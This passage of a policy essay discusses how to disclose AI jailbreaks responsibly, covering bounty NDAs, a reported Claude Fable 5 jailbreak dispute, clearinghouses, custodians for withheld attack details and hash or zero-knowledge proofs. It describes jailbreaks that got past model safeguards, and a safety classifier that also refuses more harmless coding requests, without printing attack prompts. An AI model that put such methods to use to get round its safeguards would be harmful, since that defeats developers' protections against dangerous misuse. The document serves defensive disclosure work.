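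Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that reputation is part of the explanation. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. They may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that when a developer documents its models' risks, it may be creating evidence for people who later sue it for negligence.

The evidence for these motives is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI thinks about liability, but not that fear of liability shaped its NDA or made any developer ignore a report.

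Broad NDAs may also drive away the people developers most want to hear from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Others there complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published a count of the researchers who stay away.

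### A narrower NDA

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments, and other developers whose models had the same weakness.

These terms are close to right. They keep the most dangerous details private, and they still give the developer a reason to hurry, because the researcher may speak after a set period even if there is no fix.

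The proposed NDA would cover only prompts and outputs, leaving out automation code and working details, which can be just as useful to an attacker. The proposal's phrase "at a high level" is also too vague for a contract. Even a few high-level words about Icaro Lab's poetry jailbreak reveal most of the attack. The researcher and developer should instead attach a list of the finding's parts and mark each one as public, restricted or permanently withheld.

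Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish the rubrics they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Where developers grade submissions themselves, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. A developer that overruled the expert in most appeals, rather than just one, would then have to explain why.

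They also ask for bounties that run all year and cover several kinds of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI now partly meet this request with permanent biological programmes, but they haven't loosened the NDA.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement over an unpublished jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

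The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials called the source a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the order came when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that the government's letter contained no details and that the company had received only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

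Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her and that the report showed "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Her opinion carries some weight because she knows the field and has publicly criticised companies that make researchers sign NDAs, so she is unlikely to favour corporate secrecy. But Anthropic chose her, and she was judging one report. CNAS mentions jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

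When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this code in its first statement. It added that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, and named eight of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers very little. But Anthropic didn't name the flaws, so nobody else could repeat the comparison. If it had named any that already had patches, outsiders could have tested the weaker models without seeing Amazon's prompts.

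The government and Anthropic ended the suspension without publicly settling how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It might have trained the classifier whether the jailbreak was minor or serious, so the fix doesn't show who was right. The public evidence favours Anthropic, which supplied nearly all of it.

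The dispute also showed that telling governments is risky, because officials can act quickly and drastically, and may do so on a partial account. A researcher who reports to a government should send the developer the same written evidence at the same time, including the results of running the same requests on other models, so that both sides are at least discussing the same evidence.

Choosing a reviewer in advance would be better still. Moussouris could give a quick opinion partly because the jailbreak concerned software, where it is fairly easy to check whether weaker models find the same flaws. With a biological jailbreak, a reviewer might need to judge whether a laboratory procedure would work without being able to test it safely. Finding a suitable expert after access has been suspended would take too long.

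### An independent clearinghouse

A researcher with one finding has little power to negotiate with a large company. Several groups therefore want an outside organisation to receive reports and apply the same terms to every developer.

Two parts of the 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarise would help. The first is a standard report form that records the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw, which policies the output breaks and how often the problem appears. The second is the proposed coordination centre, which would send each report to everyone affected. The paper also recommends that developers accept anonymous reports. This would lower the legal risk, but an anonymous researcher would find it harder to enforce an agreement.

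In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends AI flaw reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step and note that it depends on developers choosing to engage.

Their own clearinghouse would go further by checking who submitters are, grading every jailbreak on one rubric with help from specialists, and notifying all affected developers and governments together. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix.

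Those statistics could replace much of the pressure on developers that researchers give up by staying silent. Customers and regulators could see, for example, that one developer took five months to fix a serious jailbreak while its competitors took three weeks, without anyone publishing the attack. This would only work if developers couldn't remove cases from the record by having them graded as trivial.

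Funding is a weak point, because a clearinghouse that depends on developers' money may hesitate to embarrass them. CNAS's plan would avoid this by having US government bodies grade jailbreaks. Those bodies would also test each jailbreak across the industry's models. But the Fable 5 dispute was between a developer and the government, so a government body wouldn't have been a neutral judge. An organisation with several sources of funding, and outside experts to hear appeals, seems more likely to earn the trust of both developers and the government.

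Developers already share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, a researcher shouldn't assume that telling one member will warn the others.

A researcher also shouldn't wait for a clearinghouse before reporting. Anyone who already has a jailbreak should tell the other affected developers, and the relevant government body if the danger warrants it, before signing an NDA with any one company. If that company then refuses reasonable terms, the researcher can decline the bounty and use an open reporting channel, after checking it for hidden conditions. This may mean giving up as much as $50,000, a lot of money for an independent researcher, but the developer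 is in effect paying that money for the right to decide whether the public ever hears about the problem.

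## Store the withheld part and share it with those who need it

After a researcher and a developer agree on what stays private, someone has to keep it safe and decide who else may see it. Barton-Cooper does both for his own template, using a short request form. That works for one finding and one conscientious person, but he may change careers or tire of vetting strangers long before people stop using the last vulnerable model.

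Biologists have tried a more durable arrangement. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft published a weakness in the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA, but gave the riskiest data to an independent non-profit that decides who can have access.

### The Paraphrase Project

Several companies make DNA to order. A scientist designs a protein on a computer and orders the DNA that encodes it. Before the company makes the DNA, screening software compares the order with known toxins and pathogens. Because the software checks for similarity, it may miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same job as a known one.

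In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to rewrite the toxin ricin in thousands of ways, aiming to change the protein's sequence while preserving its structure. Almost all of the variants got through screening. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, said in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that 10,000 of them passed easily.

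Horvitz took the results to a workshop that October, where the US National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised him not to distribute them. The team quietly brought in the companies that could fix the problem. It reasoned that anyone else who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be told. There was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them", Beal said in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

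Wittmann said on Microsoft's podcast that the first patches took a week or two. The team then tested the software on rewritten versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Around July 2024, the team reported the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations.

Before the patch, the software caught almost none of the ricin variants. On the larger set, the unpatched programs' results varied, and some programs caught barely any variants. The patched programs caught almost all of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but a small fraction still got through, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so how many would have been toxic is unknown.

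The team later tested whether an attacker could evade the patched software by ordering a gene in pieces. For *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 dangerous sequences into about 700,000 fragments. They scored each program from −1 to 1, where 1 means it flagged every dangerous sequence and no harmless one. The four programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on fragments of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). Two of them handled these fragments well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones.

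These results are encouraging, but the test included only variants that at least three of the four programs had already caught when screening them whole, so it doesn't show how the software handles pieces of the variants that got through. Wittmann and colleagues also warn that the current approach will fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

### A year and a half deciding what to publish

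The team spent far longer deciding what to publish than working on the patch. Wittmann said the decision took a year and a half to nearly two years. Government officials and biosecurity experts gave contradictory advice, some urging full openness and others saying the details should never come out. Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the work from, according to The Tech. Peer reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

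The team then compared each item with what an attacker could already do using the free tools. If publishing the item wouldn't change the risk, it could go into the paper, and a lot of information missing from the team's 2024 preprint went back in this way. The team sorted the rest into three tiers, which correspond closely to parts of a jailbreak finding:

| Restricted material | What it would save an attacker | Closest part of a jailbreak finding |
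|---|---|---|
| Rewritten protein sequences | Setting up the tools and generating the sequences | Attack strings |
| The same sequences, marked to show which ones screening had caught | Finding out which ones get through | Attack strings, marked to show which models they work on |
| The complete code | Building a system that produces more | Automation code |

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now handles requests for all three. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the arrangement allows material to be released once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting permanently.

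Science accepted the paper on these terms. Horvitz believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such a scheme before.

### An access request, step by step

IBBIS asks applicants for their identity, affiliation and intended use. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe in more detail how such checks could work. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and based many of the checks on how DNA companies vet their customers. It covers AI tools for biology rather than jailbreaks, but a custodian of jailbreaks could use much the same sequence:

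1. The applicant proves who they are. For a low-risk tool, Carter and Butchello would check an email address or phone number. For a riskier one, they suggest a video call or a government identity document.
2. The applicant shows a connection to relevant work, such as an institutional address, publications or conference talks.
3. The applicant explains what the material is for. At the highest of the framework's four risk levels, the custodian would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. A custodian of jailbreaks should also ask which defence the applicant wants to test, and whether a redacted copy would be enough.
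4. A committee decides. IBBIS uses biosecurity experts. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted search terms or sequences on a biology platform, allows up to 30 days for review. An academic can usually wait a month, but a developer whose model is under attack can't, so affected developers need a faster route.
5. The applicant signs an agreement. IBBIS tailors its agreements to the user and includes non-disclosure terms. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello would forbid recipients to pass the material on, and they suggest asking for a proper signature instead of a click. O’Neil and Deacy, in *Getting & Managing Data Access*, describe similar protections for N3C, a collection of US patient records. Its users agree to report a leak within two business days, and N3C reviews results before anyone exports them.
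6. A rejected applicant learns why and can respond. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the podcast that IBBIS would list its reasons and invite the applicant to reply. The reply goes back to IBBIS, though. An appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision would be fairer.

Alexanian said that IBBIS designed the process around reasons to refuse people, and that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access. Microsoft's accounts date from the scheme's launch and don't include the number of applications IBBIS has received or approved. The scheme was still in use in July 2026, when Wittmann and colleagues restricted their data on fragments in the same way.

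Any custodian should publish yearly totals of requests, approvals and refusals for each tier, along with typical waiting times. Readers could then judge how much the scheme restricts research, and the figures would not help an attacker. If IBBIS had approved 30 of 40 requests, for example, the scheme would be a modest inconvenience to science, but if it had approved only 3, the scheme would be close to a ban.

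### Applicants without an institution

Requiring an affiliation is the check most likely to turn away people with good reasons for access. The University of Bristol shares its most sensitive category of data only after an applicant's host institution has signed an agreement (*Accessing research data held in the repository*). An applicant with no host institution can't meet that condition. Carter and Butchello found that checks of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the judgment.

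This would matter even more for jailbreaks than for biology. People who work on dangerous proteins generally need an institution's laboratory, but some of the best jailbreakers work alone, and some, such as Pliny, use a pseudonym. A custodian that required a university address would exclude people who could find the next attack before a criminal does.

A record of past reports would be a better test of reliability than an email address. For example, two developers could confirm that an applicant has privately reported serious jailbreaks and kept them confidential. IBBIS already accepts a good explanation from someone who has no affiliation. The custodian would still need the researcher's legal name for the agreement, but it could keep the name secret and let the researcher publish under a pseudonym.

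### What is different about a jailbreak

Much of the IBBIS arrangement would suit jailbreaks with little change, including the tiers, the outside committee, the written reasons for refusal and the endowment. But three differences make jailbreaks harder to guard.

An attack string may be only a page long, so a recipient can photograph it or paste it into a chat, and can probably remember the main idea after deleting the file. An agreement to return or destroy it therefore protects less than it would for a dataset of tens of thousands of sequences.

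The string may also work immediately. Alexanian pointed out that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which gives DNA companies a chance to intervene. But anyone with access to an unpatched model can use a leaked jailbreak within minutes. They would still have to turn the model's answer into a weapon, but they would already have the dangerous information, and the developer may have no way to get it back.

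Finally, many more people try to misuse AI models than synthetic DNA. The head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, told WBHM that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thought the true number of people attempting misuse might be close to zero, unlike in cybersecurity. IBBIS can be fairly welcoming if almost every applicant is honest. Someone guarding a working jailbreak should expect more dishonest requests, many of them from people who want to show off rather than build a weapon.

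Letting applicants use the attack without seeing it solves all three problems for many of them. Carter and Butchello recommend something similar for biological AI tools: a custodian can run the tool on its own computers and let users send it queries. They would accept weaker vetting for this than for a full copy. At the highest risk level, someone who wants a copy needs a specific project that requires it, while someone who only sends queries needs a reason for access.

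One US national laboratory goes further with its detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the country. When a federal agency has a question, the laboratory runs the model itself and presents the results in briefings. The computing required limits how often it can do this, and the secrecy makes the work hard to publish.

Running a jailbreak usually takes far less computing power. Suppose a small company has built a classifier and wants to know whether it stops a withheld attack. It could send the classifier to the custodian, which would run the attack and report that the classifier caught, say, 870 of 1,000 attempts. The company would get this result without receiving the attack string.

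The custodian must run the classifier on its own machines, because a company that ran the test itself could record every prompt. It should return only totals, after checking that the results contain no text from the attack. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer will see the attack string during the test, so the custodian should run the test only if that developer is entitled to the string.

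This wouldn't satisfy everyone, because researchers trying to understand why an attack works and developers trying to block close variants need to read the attack itself. But it would greatly reduce the number of copies and give students and small firms something useful after a much lighter check.

### Who should hold it

None of the possible custodians is best in every respect.

| Custodian | Incentives | Security | Continuity | Reach |
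|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Wants credit and good relations with colleagues | Often a personal computer | Ends with a change of job or interest | People the researcher knows |
| Developer | Wants a fix, but also a good reputation | Usually strong against outsiders | Good while the company and its priorities last | Good inside the company, poor among critics and rivals |
| Government institute | Public safety, sometimes mixed with intelligence or political aims | Usually strong, with staff trained to vet people | Depends on budgets and elections | Good within the country, weaker abroad |
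| Industry body | Wants to protect its members, including from embarrassment | As weak as its most careless member | Depends on members' fees | Fast among members, poor outside |
| Independent non-profit | Its mission, and the wishes of its funders | Varies; may have few staff | Poor without an endowment and a named successor | Anyone it is willing to vet |

A developer needs the full attack, but it is less clear whether it should also control everyone else's access. Developers already vet outsiders for other purposes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, invites organisations to explain who they are and how they would use its models. That is reasonable for a company's own product, but someone who requests the details of a jailbreak may want to show that the company's fix doesn't work. The company would then be deciding whether to help a critic.

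Social media research offers two possible models for sharing withheld jailbreak details. Researchers who want to use the Meta Content Library apply through Meta. For data from a study of the 2020 US election, they apply to SOMAR, a separate archive, and can use the data only inside its secure system. The SOMAR model is better suited to jailbreaks because the company under study doesn't decide who gets access.

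Government laboratories have practical strengths. Staff at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures that smaller organisations struggled to afford. EBRC (2026), a US research consortium in engineering biology, wants Congress to fund a trial of managed access to biological data and the White House's science bodies to write one agreement for all users. A standard agreement would save everyone legal fees and be just as useful for sharing jailbreak details.

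The difficulty is finding a host that researchers trust. Carter and Butchello report that scientists in other countries might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists may fear losing funding or being intimidated if they identify themselves and their interests. An AI safety institute, such as the UK's, seems a better host than an intelligence agency, which might want to keep a good attack working.

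An independent non-profit is probably the best main custodian, if it has adequate funding. IBBIS is a small example. It started inside NTI and became an independent Swiss foundation in February 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)*. An organisation that young can't yet show that it will last for decades, so the endowment and the plan for a successor matter.

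Few researchers could fund an endowment themselves. If storage and vetting cost $50,000 a year and a fund could safely pay out 4% of its value, the fund would need $1.25 million. Having one custodian hold many findings makes more sense, perhaps as part of the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed.

A second organisation, such as a government institute, should hold an encrypted backup. Otherwise the only complete record could disappear when the non-profit closes, and developers could no longer test new models against the attack. The second organisation shouldn't grant anyone access while the main custodian is still operating, because applicants would soon learn which of the two was easier to persuade.

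Even a well-meaning custodian can become careless. Carter and Butchello concede that decisions about legitimacy rest on good-faith judgment, and a tired reviewer with 200 applications may start approving anyone with a university address. A funder could check for this by occasionally submitting convincing applications from fictitious people. It should also include some honest-looking applicants from obscure institutions, because a custodian who rejects everyone would never approve a criminal but would also withhold the details from people who need them.

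### Sharing between developers

Developers whose models are vulnerable shouldn't have to apply for the withheld details like everyone else. The details could be sent to several of these developers at once under the information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum.

It is unclear how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's request for figures suggests that even people who regularly report jailbreaks can't tell. A few figures would show this: how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how long they took to share them, and how many recipients confirmed that their own models were vulnerable.

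Developers may share less than would be ideal, because a developer that warns its rivals admits that its safeguards failed and saves them the work of finding the problem. But a weapons attack carried out with any company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, so developers may share the most alarming jailbreaks quickly and neglect the rest.

DNA screening has a similar body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe its experience as insiders, since two of the three worked on the Paraphrase Project. They say that a weakness in one screening program tends to appear in others, much as a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Members had to respond jointly to more than one possible flaw. The consortium drew up data-sharing agreements modelled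 on those in cybersecurity and is now setting up a permanent working group. An agreement permits companies to share, but someone still has to receive the report, work out who is affected and follow up with those who don't answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also can't bind developers that haven't joined, so a researcher should ask which companies will receive a report sent to the forum and contact the others directly.

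### Plan for a leak

Every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation holding an attack string has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five holders and 33% for twenty. Over ten years, the chance for five holders rises to about 64%.

The 2% figure is invented, but leak risk can have a large effect on the decision to withhold. In the earlier model of when to publish, the best wait was 59 years under one set of assumptions. Adding the leak risk from five holders cuts that to about 16 years, and with twenty holders it falls to about five years. A custodian that hands out copies freely may therefore lose most of the benefit of secrecy while still burdening honest applicants.

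The custodian can limit the damage from a leak by keeping the material encrypted on a computer with no internet connection and giving each recipient only the tier they need. It can also word each recipient's copy slightly differently. If one version turns up online, the custodian will know whose copy it was, unless the leaker rewrote the text first. The custodian needn't keep most elicited output once an expert has assessed it, except for any sample a later reviewer will need.

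The custodian should also keep an up-to-date list of people to call at each affected developer. If the custodian calls on the first day of a leak, the developer can quickly block the exact text on its own servers while it works on the variants. Without that call, the developer might not learn of the leak until a week later, from social media.

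## Earn credit and let others verify the claim

Publishing a working exploit shows that the researcher had it by the publication date, lets anyone run it to check that it works, and gives other people something to cite. A researcher who withholds the attack string has to find separate ways to show when they had the finding, provide evidence that it is real, and earn recognition that counts in a career.

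| Method | Proves possession by a date | Shows that the attack works | Counts in a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment (a dated digital fingerprint of the report) | Yes | No | Very little by itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a proof that keeps the secret hidden) | Yes, if dated | For some calculations; not yet for jailbreaks | Some, though nobody can build on the secret |
| Named credit in a public security note | Yes, from the date of the note | Only as far as someone checked | Yes |
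| Public summary without the prompt | Yes, from the date of the summary | Only if the publisher tested it | Yes, if it names the researcher |
| Bounty payment | To the developer | By the developer's own standard | Little, if an NDA forbids mentioning the finding |
| Developer's public confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it names the researcher |
| Test by an independent institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it names the researcher |
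| Confidential peer review | From the date of submission | Partly; reviewers may not run the attack | Yes, especially at universities |

### Fix the date with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file or to make two files with the same string. A researcher can therefore publish the hash of a report and keep the report private:

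1. Write the full report, including the attack string, the models and settings, the test results and the researcher's name.
2. Have a computer generate a random value r, 256 bits long.
3. Compute c = SHA-256(r ‖ report), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. Publish c somewhere that records the date independently, such as a mailing list with a public archive.
5. Keep exact copies of r and the report. Losing r, or saving the report in another format, ruins the commitment.
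6. If someone disputes the date, give r and the report to a judge whom both sides accept. The judge recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

The random value r matters most when the file is short, because someone who suspected what the attack looked like could otherwise hash thousands of likely wordings and check whether one matched c. Having to guess r as well makes this infeasible.

People who use hash commitments often reveal the file to everyone eventually. For a jailbreak, that would publish the attack, so the researcher should show the file only to a carefully chosen judge. The custodian that already stores the withheld part is a good choice because nobody has to make another copy.

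The judge may not need the whole report. A researcher can hash each part of the finding with its own random value, then publish a single hash of the list of hashes. To prove they had the attack string without revealing the elicited output, they show the judge the string, its random value and the list of hashes.

A matching hash proves only that someone had this exact file by the date c appeared, not that the attack works, that the person who published c invented it, or that nobody else had it earlier. Until the file is revealed, nobody can tell from the hash whether it contains a universal jailbreak or unrelated text. Someone could also publish hashes of fifty untested prompts and later reveal only the one that worked, so a judge should ask how many other commitments that person has made.

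Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard uses this method for software flaws, listing a hash of each finding's details. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic has notified the software's maintainer, and Anthropic adds detail to the entry as disclosure proceeds. A registry of jailbreaks could do the same and add the developer's name, the severity grade and the date of the fix, but never the attack string.

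Anthropic's dates come from its own records, though, and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. They help track progress but wouldn't settle a dispute about who was first. A jailbreak registry should itself record the date it receives each hash.

### Google's proof without the circuits

In March 2026, Google tried to prove that a dangerous result was real while keeping it secret. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it, although nobody has built one yet. Google's researchers had designed circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for the attack that needed about half the memory of the best comparable design and less than half as many of the most resource-intensive operations.

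Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had published similar work before and expected to publish this too. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time people questioned whether publishing was wise. He thought a capable quantum computer was unlikely to exist within years, but put the chance above 10%. If one arrived that soon, some companies wouldn't have replaced their cryptography yet, and the circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

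As a compromise, the team published an estimate of the computing resources the attack requires but not the circuits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, argue that defenders need an accurate estimate, because those who think the attack requires more resources than it does may put off the switch to safer cryptography. But an estimate from Google without evidence could also have done harm, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that an unsubstantiated estimate can itself be an attack on cryptocurrencies.

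So the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Security researchers had wanted to use such proofs for years. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced a four-year project to let researchers prove that a program was exploitable. DARPA (2021), the US defence research agency that funded the project, hoped researchers could convince a software maker that they held an exploit without revealing so much that they lost the reward. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* describes a tool, from the same DARPA programme, that can prove software has a flaw without showing where. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier work had mostly demonstrated the idea on previously reported flaws, whereas Google used it for a new attack.

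Google's proof covered point addition, the most expensive step of the attack. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A public program read the secret circuit and published its SHA-256 hash.
2. The program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so Google couldn't choose easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the memory and expensive operations used.
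4. Other software turned the record of that run into a short certificate. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^(−130). A few errors don't matter, because the quantum attack still usually succeeds.

Google also committed to its circuits by publishing their hashes. The hashes changed between the first and second versions of the paper, although the circuits hadn't. Babbush and colleagues explain that they first hashed the circuits as their program stored them, and later hashed the original files. Google could explain the change because it had kept the old code. A lone researcher whose hash no longer matches might look dishonest, so they should record exactly which file they hashed and how.

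Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covered only one step of the attack, and that the estimate of how large a quantum computer the attack would need depended on hardware that doesn't exist at that scale. Outsiders could verify the claim Google had chosen to make, but they couldn't look for mistakes or improvements in the circuits.

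### A forgery in April and a match by June

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had an even better circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Google's program had bugs. One let a circuit perform resource-intensive operations that the program didn't count, and another let it erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. According to the forged proof, the circuit used none of these resource-intensive operations, when it really used about six million.

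Any expert would have been suspicious of a zero, but the company could have forged almost any number, and a more plausible one would have been much harder to catch. Google's verification software accepted the fake. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues noted the repair in their revised paper. Their original result was unaffected.

The forgery illustrates Trail of Bits' point that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. One participant in the online discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* had overlooked this in calling Google's proof arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its code and good instructions. Anyone who withholds a finding should publish as much as possible of the method for checking it.

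The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Gidney congratulated a French researcher, Schrottenloher, on being the first to match Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that use about 1.5% more memory than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher released his designs and code so that others could reproduce the result.

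*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes further improvements from an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to design the most efficient circuit. Each entry's score was its number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation). By 26 July, the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, so Long and colleagues also built a version that would fit into the complete attack. The table below gives the qubit and Toffoli gate counts for that version.

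| Circuit for point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Open to inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, least memory | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits forgery | 1,164 | 0 claimed, 6.0 million used | Yes, but it can't run on a quantum computer |
| Schrottenloher, least memory | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Yes |
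| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, July design adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | About 1.7 million | Yes |

### What Gidney concluded

Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on another quantum algorithm, and multiplication is the part of point addition that takes the most computation. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers could work out the key idea, and Schrottenloher did. A researcher who withholds a jailbreak should therefore reread their own old papers, talks and code before assuming that the public package is safe.

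Even without that clue, Gidney thinks such proofs would fail. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and because quantum computing is a small field, the number working on that problem could easily grow a hundredfold. He says Google's paper directly led to the contest. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, and violent people can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

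In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson says Google's choice reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction would need and didn't publish the figure. But Google disclosed more than they did. It announced that it had an answer and said how good the answer was, which gave everyone else a target.

How much of this applies to a jailbreak depends on the model. Attackers already know that Grok 4.5 is easy to jailbreak, so they would learn little from the announcement of one more attack. Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's audit, so attackers would learn from proof of a universal jailbreak that a longer search might succeed. A lone researcher known to have the only copy is in the most danger of being threatened, which is another good reason to use a custodian and say so publicly.

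Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He thinks the proof's benefits were negligible, but that seems too harsh. After Google's announcement, Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers, even though it complained about the secrecy. It's hard to know how much of that advice was due to the proof and how much to Google's reputation. Still, at least one group of defenders acted on a number that later turned out to be sound.

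His advice also suits quantum circuits better than weapons jailbreaks. Nobody can use the circuits until someone builds a quantum computer that can run them, and defenders can replace their cryptography in the intervening years. A published jailbreak works immediately on any model that is still vulnerable.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to prove

A zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak would be more complex than Google's task in almost every way. It would have to show that a secret prompt makes a particular model give dangerous help.

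Google could run the whole calculation itself, but a researcher who attacks a closed model can't, because only the developer has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Qu, Sun and colleagues developed a way to prove that a language model produced a given answer in *zkGPT*, but the company that runs the model makes the proof. They also criticise earlier methods as inefficient. If a researcher needs the developer's cooperation anyway, a signed statement from the developer would be much easier than such a proof.

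Because a language model's answers vary, the researcher would also need to prove a success rate over many attempts and show that they hadn't left out the failures.

The hardest part is deciding whether an answer is harmful. Google's program could check each answer with arithmetic. A proof about a jailbreak would need a grader, probably another AI model, and would show only that the grader rated the answer harmful. A dishonest researcher could search for nonsense that the grader scored highly, much as Trail of Bits looked for inputs that fooled Google's counter. They could also write a prompt that contained the dangerous information and asked the model to repeat it, and the proof would be valid even though the model had added nothing.

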